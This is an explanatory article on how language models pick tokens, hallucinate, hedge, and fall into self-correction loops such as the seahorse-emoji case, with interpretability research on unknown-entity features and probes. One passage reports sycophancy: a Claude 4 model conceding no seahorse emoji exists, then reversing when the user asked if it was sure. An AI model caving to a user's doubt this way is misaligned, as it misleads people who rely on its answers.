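# Self-correction loops and other failures of language models that are unsure of a fact

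## How a language model produces an answer, and what it can do when it lacks one

A large language model is a program that computes how probable each possible next piece of text is, given the text so far. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on such models and write a reply by repeating this prediction. They follow the same procedure when a question asks for a fact the model never learned in training, or about a thing that does not exist (the seahorse emoji is the best-known example). The reply may then contain an invented fact or a vague half-answer. It may also turn into a self-correction loop, in which the model asserts and retracts answers without settling on one, or it may never stop. All of these behaviours depend on how a model generates text, so this section first describes a single step of generation.

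### From text to probabilities

A language model works on tokens, which are words, parts of words, or one or more bytes of a symbol. A separate program, the tokenizer, cuts the text into these tokens. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, describe a widely used method, byte-pair encoding. It starts from single bytes, finds the pair of neighbours that occurs most often in a large body of text, merges that pair into a new token, and repeats this tens of thousands of times. The finished vocabulary has roughly 50,000 to 200,000 tokens. Most common English words get their own token, while rarer words are split into pieces. For example, a tokenizer whose training text lacked "lower" could still represent it as "low" plus "er". Most emojis take four bytes in the standard encoding of text, so an emoji without its own token needs several tokens.

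Each token then becomes a vector, that is, a long list of numbers. In a transformer, the standard design for large language models, this vector passes through a stack of layers, and Jurafsky and Martin put the usual height of the stack at 12 to 96 layers or more. The running vector at each token position is the residual stream. Every layer reads from it and adds to it, using two components. Attention brings in information from the current and earlier positions, never from later ones. The feed-forward network works on the vector at its own position alone. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the arithmetic, which in simplified notation is

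hₖ = hₖ₋₁ + aₖ + fₖ

where hₖ is the residual stream after layer k, and aₖ and fₖ are what attention and the feed-forward network add there.

After the last layer, the model normalises the final vector and multiplies it by a matrix to get one score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns these scores into probabilities that add up to one by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results.

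Suppose someone asks a model in which month the fictional Harrowmere Bridge opened. The correct answer is June, but the model has only a weak basis for any answer. Its reply so far reads "The Harrowmere Bridge opened in", and for simplicity only three tokens can come next: "March" with a logit of 2, "June" with 1 and "October" with 0. Raising e to these powers gives 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which sum to 11.11. Dividing each value by this sum gives "March" a probability of 66.5%, "June" 24.5% and "October" 9%.

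### Choosing the token

Decoding is the step that picks one token from the model's list of probabilities. The simplest method is greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, here "March". The usual alternative is sampling, which picks a token at random, weighted by probability, so "June" would come up about one time in four. Jurafsky and Martin (2026) note that greedy decoding tends to produce generic, repetitive text, while unrestricted sampling picks improbable tokens often enough to produce strange sentences. Most systems therefore adjust how they sample.

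Temperature is the most common adjustment. The decoding software divides every logit by the temperature before applying softmax. A temperature below 1 widens the gaps between the logits, which makes the highest-scoring token more likely, and a temperature above 1 narrows them.

| Temperature | March | June | October |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 86.7% | 11.7% | 1.6% |
| 1 | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% |
| 2 | 50.6% | 30.7% | 18.6% |

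At a temperature of 0.1 "March" passes 99.9%, and as the temperature approaches zero the draw becomes greedy decoding. (Division by zero is impossible, so software treats a setting of zero as an instruction to decode greedily.)

Changing the temperature adds no information about the bridge. Greedy decoding gives the same wrong month every time, which looks like confidence. A higher temperature gives the right month more often, but only because it spreads the guesses more widely. Herbold and Lemmerich (2026), in *A Formal Framework for Uncertainty Analysis of Text Generation*, say that changing the temperature effectively means using a different language model. That seems right for anyone estimating a model's uncertainty from its answers, because ten identical replies at a low temperature may hide a distribution spread across several answers.

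### What follows from writing one token at a time

The model adds the chosen token to the input and runs the whole computation again for the next one. Jurafsky and Martin give the example of asking who wrote *The Origin of Species*. "Charles" is a very likely first token, and once it is in the text, "Darwin" becomes the most probable next token. Herbold and Lemmerich write the probability of the i-th token of a reply as P(Yᵢ | X, Y₁, …, Yᵢ₋₁), where X is the prompt and the Ys are the tokens of the reply.

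This procedure gives the model no way to delete what it has written. Suppose it has written "March" and the computation a few tokens later favours "June". The model can only add more text, such as "Sorry, it was June", and "March" remains there for the reader and for every later step of the computation. An outside program could delete the passage and start again from an earlier point, but ordinary decoding includes no such step. Word order makes the problem worse. A reply that opens with "Yes, there is" has asserted that something exists before the model produces the token that names it.

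An error also becomes evidence for the tokens that follow it. Once "March" is drawn from the three candidates, it becomes part of the context, and the formula above treats it exactly as it treats the words of the question. Nothing in the text shows that "June" had a one-in-four chance. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) describes the choice as converting a spread of possible errors into one fixed error that all later steps inherit. If the reply goes on to describe the opening ceremony, spring weather is now more probable than summer weather, and that detail in turn supports March. *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023) named this pattern "hallucination snowballing". The same dependence on earlier tokens makes "Darwin" follow "Charles", so the mechanism is not a defect in itself.

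A language model stops generating text when the decoding step picks a special end-of-sequence token, which is a candidate at every step along with the rest of the vocabulary. Otherwise, the text continues until it reaches an external limit, such as a maximum number of tokens. The model has no separate test for whether it has answered the question.

The length of a reply depends heavily on the probability of the end-of-sequence token. If that token had a constant 1% chance at each step, fewer than 1 in 100 sampled replies would still be running after 500 tokens. With a 0.01% chance, about 95 in 100 would be. Real probabilities vary with the text, and they should rise sharply once a reply sounds complete. Under greedy decoding, a reply ends only if the end-of-sequence token is the most probable token at some step, so a token that always ranks second is never picked, however high its probability.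 *A Non-monotonic Self-terminating Language Model* (Choi, Cho and Lee, 2022) lists non-termination separately from repetition and from stopping too early. This distinction is useful because a text can repeat itself for a while and then end, or run on without repeating anything.

### Where the probabilities come from

Training sets the numbers inside the model that determine all these scores. It proceeds in stages, and the stages reward different things.

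A language model is first pretrained to predict the next token across an enormous body of text, much of it from the web. The loss on each prediction is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. During pretraining, the model always receives the actual preceding text, even where its own prediction was wrong, so it is not trained to continue from its own mistakes.

Instruction tuning continues the training on questions and requests paired with suitable responses. This turns a program that continues documents into one that answers. Developers usually add preference training, in which people compare two replies and the model learns to produce the kind they rated higher.

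Reasoning training produces reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought (working text) before the final answer. The model typically makes many attempts at problems with checkable answers, and training raises the probability of the attempts that reach the correct answer. The model still generates its chain of thought token by token, so all the consequences above apply to it, including the need for a token to end it.

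Jurafsky and Martin point out that training a model to produce predictable and coherent text does not ensure that the text is true. A model "knows" that a bridge opened in June if it has learned to give "June" a high probability in the right contexts, however the question is worded. For an obscure bridge, it may have learned only which words generally follow "opened in".

### Not knowing, and having nothing to know

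A model can produce a spread-out distribution like the one for the bridge even when it isn't missing any knowledge. If it is asked to name any month, "March", "June" and "October" may get similar probabilities, and all of them are good answers. If it is asked for the capital of Scotland, the probabilities may split between replies that begin "The capital" and replies that begin "It is", though both are certain to name Edinburgh.

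The standard term for uncertainty due to missing knowledge is epistemic uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the question or the world. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) illustrates the difference with a fair coin. More training data can reduce epistemic uncertainty, but no amount would allow a better prediction than 50% for heads. Ambiguous prompts are another source of aleatoric uncertainty. *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that an ambiguous prompt has several plausible responses because it has several readings, and that even a perfect model could not remove the ambiguity.

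*Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models* (2024) perhaps draws the distinction most clearly, using artificial questions. The answer to each epistemic question was drawn at random once and then kept, so a model could memorise it. The answer to each aleatoric question was drawn again every time the model encountered it, so there was nothing to memorise. Ordinary questions are rarely so easy to classify. Herbold and Lemmerich leave the distinction out of their framework, partly because the line is not always clear and partly because the same calculations work for both kinds of uncertainty. That is reasonable for measuring total uncertainty, but the distinction is necessary for judging a reply, because someone who asked about the bridge may need an apology that would be no use to someone who asked for any month.

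A model may lack a fact about something real, or it may be asked about something that does not exist. The Harrowmere Bridge has an opening month, and a model that lacks it could in principle learn it from one good document. But suppose that no such bridge was ever built. Then every month is wrong, and so is "I don't know when it opened", at least by implication, since it grants that the bridge opened. The correct reply is that the bridge does not exist. To give it, a model needs either a statement in its training text that there is no such bridge, or such thorough coverage of bridges that the absence of this one is evidence that it does not exist. Explicit statements that something does not exist are presumably scarce, because people write far more about what exists. The wording of the question also makes a denial less likely, because the name of a month is a far more natural continuation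 of "in which month did it open".

### Six outcomes

For the bridge that did open in June, the possible replies fall into six groups.

| Outcome | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Correct answer | "The bridge opened in June." |
| Hallucination | "The bridge opened in March." |
| Hedge | "It was probably March, but I may be wrong." |
| Abstention | "I don't know in which month it opened." |
| Self-correction loop | "It opened in March. No, June. Sorry, March. Actually, June. Wait…" |
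| Non-termination | "It opened in March, in March, in March…" until a limit cuts it off |

A hallucination is a plausible but false statement presented as fact. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) adds that this error differs fundamentally from a human hallucination, which is a matter of perception. A hallucination is hard to catch because it is plausible, as "March" is when the sentence needs a month. A correct answer may also be a guess. At a temperature of 1, the model in the example says "June" about a quarter of the time, and a reader who sees only that reply can't tell whether the model knew the answer or guessed it.

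The groups partly overlap. A hedge lowers the stated certainty of a claim but does not make the claim any truer. Calibration is the match between confidence and accuracy, such as whether claims marked "probably" turn out right about as often as that word suggests. Abstention covers both "I don't know" and "there is no such bridge". If the bridge does not exist, "there is no such bridge" is also the correct answer, and any month the model gives, whether "June" or "March", is a hallucination.

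Self-correction (revising one's own output) is not a failure in itself. "It opened in March. Sorry, June" is clumsy, but it gives the correct month in the end. Self-correction becomes a loop when each revision undoes the last. The loop may end by itself, with the right month, a wrong one or an apology, or it may continue until the output limit, which makes it a case of non-termination as well.

A model can also fail to stop when no fact is missing, for example while working on a mathematical problem. *Consistency of a Recurrent Language Model With Respect to Incomplete Decoding* (2020) counted a text as non-terminating if it reached a cutoff, which was 500 tokens in one test and 1,500 in others. A cutoff of 500 would be too low for a reasoning model, which can write many thousands of tokens of working before it gives a good answer.

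## The seahorse emoji and other questions that set off a loop

Unicode, the standard that gives every character on phones and computers its own number, has never contained a seahorse emoji. Many people remember one all the same. According to Emojipedia's *The Seahorse Emoji WAS Real (But Not the One You Remember)* (2026), the early Japanese emoji sets of SoftBank (1997) and NTT DoCoMo (1999) had no seahorse either, and Unicode declined a proposal for one in 2018. Emojipedia calls the memory a Mandela effect, a false memory shared by many people. The name comes from the common but mistaken recollection that Nelson Mandela died in prison in the 1980s. (A Toshiba word processor of 1988 did have a small seahorse, in the dragon's place in its zodiac symbols, but few of the people who remember the emoji can have used that machine.)

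Chatbots make the same mistake, and some then keep correcting it over and over. Know Your Meme's *Asking AI if There's a Seahorse Emoji* (2025) dates the first known screenshot to 8 October 2024, when it attracted almost no attention. The case became famous after an X user posted ChatGPT's reply to "Is there a seahorse emoji?" on 6 September 2025. The post got over 16,000 likes, and discussion peaked the following month. Most of the well-known examples come from GPT-5, but the behaviour is older than that model.

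### What the chatbots wrote

In *ChatGPT Goes Completely Haywire*, a report for the news site Futurism, Tangermann quotes several replies. One from ChatGPT begins with "Yes" and a tropical fish, lists ten more animals, and then says: "The official seahorse emoji is: 🦄—oops, no wait, that's unicorn". It then offers a dragon, a shrimp, a squid and the dragon again. Another, from GPT-5, gives the unicorn as the "FINAL ACTUAL TRUE ANSWER", followed by "stop brain". Neither excerpt reaches the right answer.

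Claude Sonnet 4 wrote a shorter reply that was just as wrong. It offered a unicorn and a wave, retracted both, and apologised for not displaying emojis reliably. It then insisted that the seahorse was "definitely" in the standard set. It treated its mistake as a display problem, so it never corrected the false claim that the emoji exists. In another Claude 4 conversation, posted on a forum, the model concluded that there was probably no such emoji, but went back to saying that there was one when the user asked whether it was sure.

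A reply can state the right answer and then contradict it. In one transcript from the same period, the model says under the label "Final Answer (verified)" that Unicode has no official seahorse emoji. A few lines later, under "ACTUAL ANSWER", it says there is one and prints a horse. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, hosts a reply that includes dozens of symbols, mock equations and a consultation with Poseidon, and at one point gives U+1F9AB, the code for the beaver emoji, as the "final answer".

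Some systems answered correctly at the time. Google's AI Mode told Tangermann that no official seahorse emoji exists and mentioned the Mandela effect. Heise's *ChatGPT turns off when asked for seahorse emoji* reports correct answers from Gemini and Meta AI, which also referred to a blog post about the phenomenon. This suggests that they had searched the web, so their answers reveal little about what the models learned in training. Gemini also failed at least once. Know Your Meme describes a screenshot from a Discord server in which Gemini called itself "a prison for emojis" and asked for it to stop.

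Tangermann blames sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to tell users what they seem to want to hear. This may explain the Claude 4 conversation in which the model reversed its answer when the user doubted it. It is a less convincing explanation for the opening "Yes", since a person who asks whether an emoji exists hasn't said which answer they want.

### Vogel's yes/no tests and the logit lens

The most detailed analysis is Theia Vogel's blog post *Why do LLMs freak out over the seahorse emoji?* (2025). Vogel asked four models whether a seahorse emoji exists, 100 times each, and told them to reply with one word. The models were GPT-5, its chat version, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B, whose internal values anyone can inspect. All four said yes every time. "Yes" is clearly their normal answer, though a model that said no 3% of the time would still have about a one in twenty chance of saying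 yes 100 times in a row.

A one-word reply contains no emoji, so the model has no symbol to look for or retract, but it still gets the fact wrong. The factual error therefore comes before any difficulty with writing the emoji.

Vogel suggests two origins for the error, in a passage quoted in duncan.dev's *llms and the seahorse emoji* (2025). The models may have learned it from the many people who claim to remember the emoji, or they may generalise from the other sea animals in Unicode, as people perhaps do too. If they generalise, they should make the same mistake about other plausible emojis that people don't commonly claim to remember. Know Your Meme's timeline has a little evidence for this, a single screenshot in which a ChatGPT user got a similar loop by asking for a dragonfly emoji. Unicode has no dragonfly emoji, and it is not a famous false memory.

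Vogel used the logit lens on Llama to see what happens when a model goes on to write the emoji. The logit lens takes the step that normally converts the last layer's output into token scores and applies it to the residual stream at a middle layer. This shows which tokens would score highest if the model stopped there. The method comes from *interpreting GPT*, a blog post about the older model GPT-2. Its results are approximate, because the middle layers' vectors go on to further layers and don't have to be in a form that suits the output step.

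Vogel found that Llama's later layers, at the position where the emoji should come next, contained tokens for parts of the word "seahorse" together with the bytes that begin an emoji. For an emoji that exists, such as a fish, this kind of combination leads to the right symbol. Llama was therefore preparing a seahorse emoji much as it would prepare a real one.

### From "seahorse plus emoji" to a fish

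Science Surf's *Is there a seahorse emoji?* (2025) reproduces a short explanation of the mechanism. It credits the explanation to Brian Huang but links to a post by Vogel as the discovery. To write a word, the model must build a final vector similar to the output vector of that word's token. To write a seahorse emoji, it builds something like "seahorse" plus "emoji". The output step compares this vector with every token in the vocabulary, finds no exact match, and selects the closest one.

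The comparison is a dot product: the model multiplies the matching entries of two vectors and adds the results. With h for the final vector and wₜ for the output vector of token t, the logit is

zₜ = wₜ · h

Real vectors have thousands of entries, and few have a simple meaning. Suppose instead that h has only three entries, which stand for "sea creature", "horse" and "emoji", and that h = (1, 0.8, 1.5).

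| Candidate | Output vector | Logit | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tropical fish emoji | (1, 0, 1) | 2.5 | 43.2% |
| Horse emoji | (0, 1, 1) | 2.3 | 35.4% |
| The word "seahorse" | (1, 1, 0) | 1.8 | 21.4% |

If a seahorse emoji existed with the output vector (1, 1, 1), its logit would be 3.3. It would have 49% of the probability, and the fish would fall to 22%. Without it, the other candidates share 100% of the probability, however badly they fit.

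The example treats each emoji as one token, but a model may also write an emoji byte by byte. The tropical fish is F0 9F 90 A0 and the horse's head is F0 9F 90 B4, so the model can write the first three bytes before selecting an animal. All 64 valid choices for the last byte already belong to other symbols, and no other sequence of tokens would produce a seahorse either. Saying that the model lacks a seahorse token is therefore slightly misleading, since it can write plenty of emojis that have no token of their own.

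Until the fish emoji appears in the reply, nothing in the text contradicts the claim that a seahorse emoji exists. Once the model has presented the fish as the seahorse emoji, "wait, that's a fish" is a likely continuation, because the model has seen the fish emoji often enough in training. Vogel argues that the model has no other way to detect that its vector will produce the wrong symbol. He speculates that reinforcement learning may help because, unlike pretraining, it trains models on text they have generated.

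When the model retracts the fish, it usually leaves its opening "Yes" in place. It therefore still tries to produce a seahorse emoji, and because the fish is now less likely, it produces a horse or a dragon, which is also wrong. Vogel found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to try a few times and then say that the emoji doesn't exist, whereas the chat version of GPT-5 went on for longer and sometimes never recovered.

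*The Model Has No Seahorse* (Spicker, 2026) goes further and argues that the model's knowledge of the world is correct and the limitation lies entirely in the output, so no amount of factual training data would fix it. I think Vogel's yes/no tests count against this, because the models gave the wrong answer without writing any emoji. So does the beaver's code in the reply hosted by Artificial Analysis. Any model can write "U+" followed by a few digits and letters, and the reply was wrong because no correct code exists. A model that has learned that there is no seahorse emoji can say so in ordinary words, without the missing symbol.

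### Correction as a pattern of text

Know Your Meme credits a rival explanation to Jasper Hajonides van der Meulen, who published it on Medium on 7 September 2025, the day after the famous post. In his account, the model answers quickly without searching, and the tokenizer splits "seahorse" into "sea" and "horse". "Sea" leads the model towards sea life, and it writes a tropical fish. A phrase such as "actually, correction" then becomes the most probable continuation, because statements followed by corrections are very common in the training data. The model retracts the fish and gets stuck in what he calls a "recursive failure loop".

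Both accounts assume that the model has learned how people write corrections. In Vogel's account, it would otherwise not comment on the mismatch. The accounts differ on what triggers each retraction, which for Vogel is the wrong emoji. If the pattern of corrections alone were enough, a reply full of corrections would tend to produce another one whatever symbol came before it.

The transcripts offer some support for both. The retractions usually identify the symbol correctly. For example, "that's unicorn" follows a unicorn, and "that's a wave" follows a wave. A stock phrase repeated from habit would not have to match the emoji so well. But the mismatch does not explain "stop brain" or the visit to Poseidon. These read like a comic routine about failing to find something, and each failed attempt makes the next line of the routine more likely. Perhaps the wrong emoji starts the loop and the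 accumulated text helps sustain it. A later section on repeated text discusses this process.

Some simple experiments could separate the two accounts.

| Experiment | If the wrong symbol triggers the retraction | If the pattern of correction is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Insert a dolphin after "The fish emoji is" | One retraction, then the fish | A retraction, possibly followed by more |
| Insert several wrong emojis with retractions, then the correct fish | The reply accepts the fish | The reply tends to retract the fish too |
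| Add a seahorse emoji to the vocabulary and train the model to use it | The loop disappears | The loop becomes rarer, but corrections may still follow |

Neither author ran tests of this kind. The logit lens shows what the vector resembles before the emoji appears, but it doesn't explain why a particular retraction follows. A method for the first two experiments already exists. The *Sleight of Word Benchmark* (2026) secretly replaces every occurrence of one word in a model's own reply and lets the model continue. A jury of other models then judges whether the reply remarks on the odd word, still gives the correct answer, or becomes incoherent or repetitive. Replacing an emoji instead of a word would be a small change.

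### A name that a model could not write

A study by MiniMax, a Chinese AI developer, tests one part of Vogel's mechanism much more directly. Users had found that the company's M2 models could not write the name of the singer Ma Jiaqi (马嘉祺), although they could give his band and the date of his debut. Unlike the seahorse emoji, "Jiaqi" has its own token, and the pretrained model wrote it without difficulty when asked who leads the band Teens in Times. The model lost that ability during later training on conversations, in which fewer than five examples contained the token.

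MiniMax compared the model before and after this training. The vector that represents "Jiaqi" as input had hardly changed, which explains why the model still understood the name, but the vector for writing it had changed a lot. Before the training, that vector's nearest neighbours were mostly other Chinese names. Afterwards, they included markers for calling software tools and fragments of encoded data. Other rare tokens had the same problem. When asked to repeat the Chinese word for "land tax" three times, the model wrote a similar-looking word meaning "advantage" three times.

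The company then trained a second version with about 500 extra conversations that asked the model to copy out shuffled lists of tokens. Together these covered the whole vocabulary of 200,064 tokens, each at least 20 times. The new version passed 13 of 16 checks, against 4 for the ordinary one, and could name the singer. In one test with a Japanese question, the share of replies containing stray Russian characters fell from 47% to 1%. (Stray Chinese characters in Korean replies fell only from 49% to 38%, and MiniMax suspects mixed-language training data.)

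This is good evidence that a model can process a word correctly and still write a neighbouring one because of a fault in the output step. The repair also shows that training can fix this fault when the right token exists, but no seahorse emoji exists. In the "land tax" reply, however, the model wrote the wrong word three times and stopped without retracting it. A substituted token is evidently not enough to cause a loop. Something else has to make a correction likely, such as an obviously wrong symbol, like a fish in place of a seahorse.

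### Glitch tokens, rare words and the NFL question

Glitch tokens are tokens in a model's vocabulary that produce strange replies when they appear in a prompt. Researchers think the usual cause is that the tokens were very rare in the training data. OpenAI's older model text-davinci-003 had one for "TheNitrome". When asked what was known about "TheNitrome", the model began to explain that curry is a type of dish. When the prompt had a space after "The", it correctly described Nitrome, a games developer. The model had the information but couldn't retrieve it from the unusual token. Glitch tokens can cause repetitive text, but they do so when the model has trouble reading the question, whereas it can read the seahorse question without difficulty.

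Spicker also compares the seahorse emoji to "ununderstandable", a rare but properly formed English word. Reddit users reported that models denied it was a word or defined it wrongly. The two cases are less alike than Spicker suggests, because a model can write the word from smaller pieces, and the reported errors are ordinary wrong answers rather than loops.

A closer parallel is the question of whether any team in American football's NFL has a name that does not end in "s". None of the 32 current teams does. Users have posted replies in which ChatGPT says yes, names a team, rejects it because it ends in "s", and tries another. These reports are anecdotes without measured rates, so they are weak evidence. If they are accurate, a missing emoji cannot explain all such loops, because a model can write every team's name. Both loops would instead begin with a claim that something exists, followed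 by candidates that visibly fail to match it. Tokens may still play some part, because a model receives "Cowboys" as one or two units rather than as separate letters.

### How models of 2026 answer

The evidence on newer models is informal. In *Is there a seahorse emoji?*, a vote run by the AI company Opper, all five models answered no, including GPT-5.4 and Sonar Pro. Sonar Pro cited Emojipedia, so it was looking the answer up. In a separate Opper vote, Grok 4.1 Fast answered no, while Kimi K2.5 answered yes and hallucinated that Unicode had approved the emoji in version 13.0.

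Neither vote is a sound test, because each model gave only one answer and was asked to choose between yes, no and maybe, which leaves little room for a loop to start. An earlier comparison, SeahorseBench's *Seahorse Benchmark* (2025), made 360 calls to models within days of the famous post and ranked them by a "delusion score", but its results predate the models of 2026.

Even a careful repeat of the original question would now be hard to interpret. Since September 2025, news reports, forum threads and Emojipedia have explained that the seahorse emoji does not exist, and newer models were probably trained on some of this text. A model may have learned that one fact and still fail on the next missing emoji. A better test would use plausible emojis that nobody has written about, ask the model both to print them and to say whether they exist, and repeat each question often enough to measure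 how many replies loop.

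## How a model registers that it does not know something

A model can give a wrong answer about a missing emoji and still contain an internal sign that the subject is unfamiliar. Researchers have looked for such a sign by recording the residual stream while a model processes names, then comparing the recordings for names that are familiar and unfamiliar to the model.

### Features for known and unknown names

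Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, studied Gemma 2, a family of small open models from Google. They used sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that learn to rewrite a residual-stream vector x as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary:

x ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + b

Each d is a fixed direction, each a is the strength of its direction on the current token, and b is a constant. Almost all the strengths are zero on any one token. The directions with nonzero strengths often match something a person can name, and researchers call them features.

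The team asked the model about basketball players, films, cities and songs. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got all of them wrong. They discarded the names in between. They scored each feature by subtracting the share of unknown names on which it was active from the share of known names on which it was active. A feature active on 90% of known names and 5% of unknown ones would score 0.85. To find features that work for any kind of name, they ranked each one by its lowest score across the four categories. The top-ranked features were in the middle layers.

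The top "known" feature is active on "12 Angry Men" and "Yellow Submarine", while the top "unknown" feature is active on "20 Angry Men", "Turquoise Submarine" and the misspelling "Michael Joordan". Features for unknown names also responded more often to the titles of 283 real songs released after the models' training data ended. The signal therefore seems to track whether the model has anything to recall, and it doesn't distinguish a new song from an invented one.

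Invented names complicate this kind of comparison because they are also rare strings of characters, which may look unusual inside a model for that reason alone. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026) tested this on Bielik, a family of Polish models, by comparing well-known people with real people the models did not know. The separation was still 0.97 to 1.00, where 1 is perfect. Rare spelling may contribute to the signal, but it can't be the main explanation.

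### Switching the features on and off

A feature that is active on unknown names might play no part in what the model does next. Ferrando and colleagues tested this by steering, which means adding a multiple α of the feature's direction d to the residual stream while the model runs:

x → x + αd

Researchers asked the chat version of Gemma 2 2B 100 questions about unknown names. Without steering, the model declined some of them. When they added the "unknown" feature, it declined nearly all of them, and it also declined a question about a famous basketball player. Adding the "known" feature lowered the refusal rate only slightly overall, but in one example it led the model to invent facts about Wilson Brown, a non-existent player it would otherwise have declined to discuss.

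The team also altered the model's weights so that no component could write along the "unknown" direction, and refusals fell sharply. The effects were similar but weaker in the larger Gemma 2 9B and in Llama 3.1 8B.

Part of the effect works through attention. Some attention heads (the units that make up an attention layer) copy facts from a name to the position where the answer begins, and they attend more to known names than to unknown ones. Adding the "unknown" feature reduced that attention even for known names. So the feature can interfere with recalling a fact as well as with the decision to answer.

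The autoencoders learned their features from the base model, before it was trained as an assistant, yet those features controlled refusals in the chat model. The model apparently learned to recognize names during pretraining, and later training made refusal depend on that recognition.

### A default refusal in Claude

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), Anthropic's study of its model Claude 3.5 Haiku, gives a more detailed account of how that attachment may work. The researchers traced the model's computation on individual prompts. They replaced part of the model with a more readable approximation, mapped which features drove which others, and tested the map by changing features in the original model.

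In one prompt, the researchers asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, using a name the model does not recognise. Features for sport push the model towards naming one, while a second group, which the researchers label "can't answer", pushes it towards an apology. This second group is activated by features for unfamiliar names and by features that respond to almost any conversation between a user and the assistant. Its effect is stronger than that of the sport features, so the model apologises. When the researchers gave the model only the text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", with no conversation around it, the model continued with "Pickleball".

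In a conversation, the model seems to decline to answer unless other features suppress that default. When it is asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, features specific to him activate more general "known entity" and "known answer" features. These suppress the "can't answer" features, and the model replies "Basketball". Turning on the same general features for Michael Batkin, an unfamiliar name, made the model name a seemingly random sport, such as chess. Turning them down for Jordan sometimes produced words such as "Underspecified".

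This mechanism fails when the name is familiar but the requested fact is missing. Asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he did not write. Several of the "known answer" features were active, though more weakly than for Jordan. When the researchers strongly suppressed these features, the model declined to answer. Without any intervention, it declined the same question about Josh Batson, who co-wrote the study and for whom none of these features were active.

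A toy calculation with invented numbers shows why partial recognition of a name can be enough for the model to answer. Suppose the "can't answer" group starts at a strength of 4, recognition of the name subtracts from it, and the push towards giving some answer is always 2.

| Name in the question | Recognition | "Can't answer" | Push to answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael Batkin | 0 | 4 | 2 | Declines |
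| Michael Jordan | 4 | 0 | 2 | "Basketball" |
| Josh Batson | 0 | 4 | 2 | Declines |
| Andrej Karpathy | 2.5 | 1.5 | 2 | Names a paper he did not write |

This calculation does not depend on whether the model has the requested fact. The real circuit may take that into account, since it includes "known answer" features as well as "known entity" ones, but in the Karpathy case some features of both kinds were active even though the model had no correct answer.

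### How much the interventions prove

These experiments are better evidence of cause than a correlation would be, because the researchers changed a feature and the reply changed with it. They show that the features *can* control refusal. It is harder to establish that they normally do, since a large enough change to a feature may have effects that never occur in ordinary use. *Does the Model Use the Feature?* (2026) points out that the vector added in *Do I Know This Entity?* was roughly twice as long as the residual stream. Lindsey and colleagues also needed feature strengths well above those in the original prompts, and they concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism. Contrary to their prediction, activating the "unknown name" features was not enough to make the model decline the Michael Jordan question. Their method gave satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts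 they tried.

I find the altered-weights experiment more convincing than the steering experiment because it removes a direction instead of adding one. Refusals probably wouldn't have fallen if the ordinary model didn't use that direction.

*Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026) reproduces the main result in a newer model, Gemma-4-12B, where it found a familiarity direction. Shifting the model's representations of famous people towards "unfamiliar" raised refusals steadily until the rate levelled off, and shifting them towards "familiar" removed the refusals. The study also found a separate refusal direction in a later layer, which suppressed refusals without changing familiarity. This supports a sequence in which the model first registers the name and a later step determines whether it declines. Random directions of equal size produced no refusals, but this comparison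 is of limited use because the study's checks flagged every one of those outputs as degenerate, and garbled text can't contain a coherent refusal.

A model that registers a name as unfamiliar may still not report this. When Ferrando and colleagues asked Gemma whether it was sure it knew a name, it leaned towards "Yes" even for unknown names, and steering changed this only slightly. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) tested several models on people's names and found that some often answered "unknown" for obscure people, while others always wrote a confident biography.

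### Predicting a wrong answer from the question

Steering deals with a few chosen features. Researchers can search more broadly with a probe, a small classifier trained on a model's internal activations, to test whether anything in the residual stream predicts if the coming answer will be right.

Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, built a very simple one. They recorded the residual stream at the last token of each question, before the model had written anything, and let the model answer. They then averaged the vectors for questions it got right (μ₊) and for those it got wrong (μ₋). The line between the two averages is w = μ₊ − μ₋, and the score for a new question with vector h is

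score = (h − μ) · w / |w|

where μ is the midpoint of the two averages. A high score predicts a right answer.

The usual measure of such a score is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen question the model got right has a higher score than a randomly chosen question it got wrong. An AUROC of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The team trained the probe on general trivia only and tested it on other subjects. For comparison, they trained a classifier on only the text of the question. The ranges cover six models of 7 to 70 billion parameters.

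| Test questions | Probe | Text-only classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.73–0.83 | 0.76–0.85 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.68–0.83 | 0.58–0.72 |
| Countries of cities | 0.73–0.88 | 0.66–0.71 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.59–0.77 | 0.57–0.64 |
| Simple sums | 0.78–0.86 | 0.34–0.53 |
| Word problems in arithmetic | 0.50–0.60 | 0.56–0.60 |

On trivia, the text-only classifier did about as well as the probe, so that result alone is weak evidence of self-knowledge. The transfer to people and cities is better evidence, because the classifier's performance dropped much more than the probe's. The evidence from medals is weaker, since the text-only classifier beat the probe for Qwen 2.5 7B, and the probe was nearly useless on word problems. The questions with the lowest scores were those to which some models replied "I don't know" even though the prompt pushed for an answer.

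Models do carry a signal about their success on mathematical questions, although a probe for missing facts, which measures something else, fails on word problems. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) trained probes on mathematical questions and reached AUROCs between 0.64 and 0.85. For GPT-OSS-20B, a reasoning model, the AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.64 as the team raised its reasoning effort from low to high, while its accuracy rose from 86.6% to 92%. A plausible explanation is that success depends increasingly on working that the model has not yet written when the probe is applied. However, a more flexible probe recovered much of the loss, so at least some of the signal was still there.

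### Recall without truth

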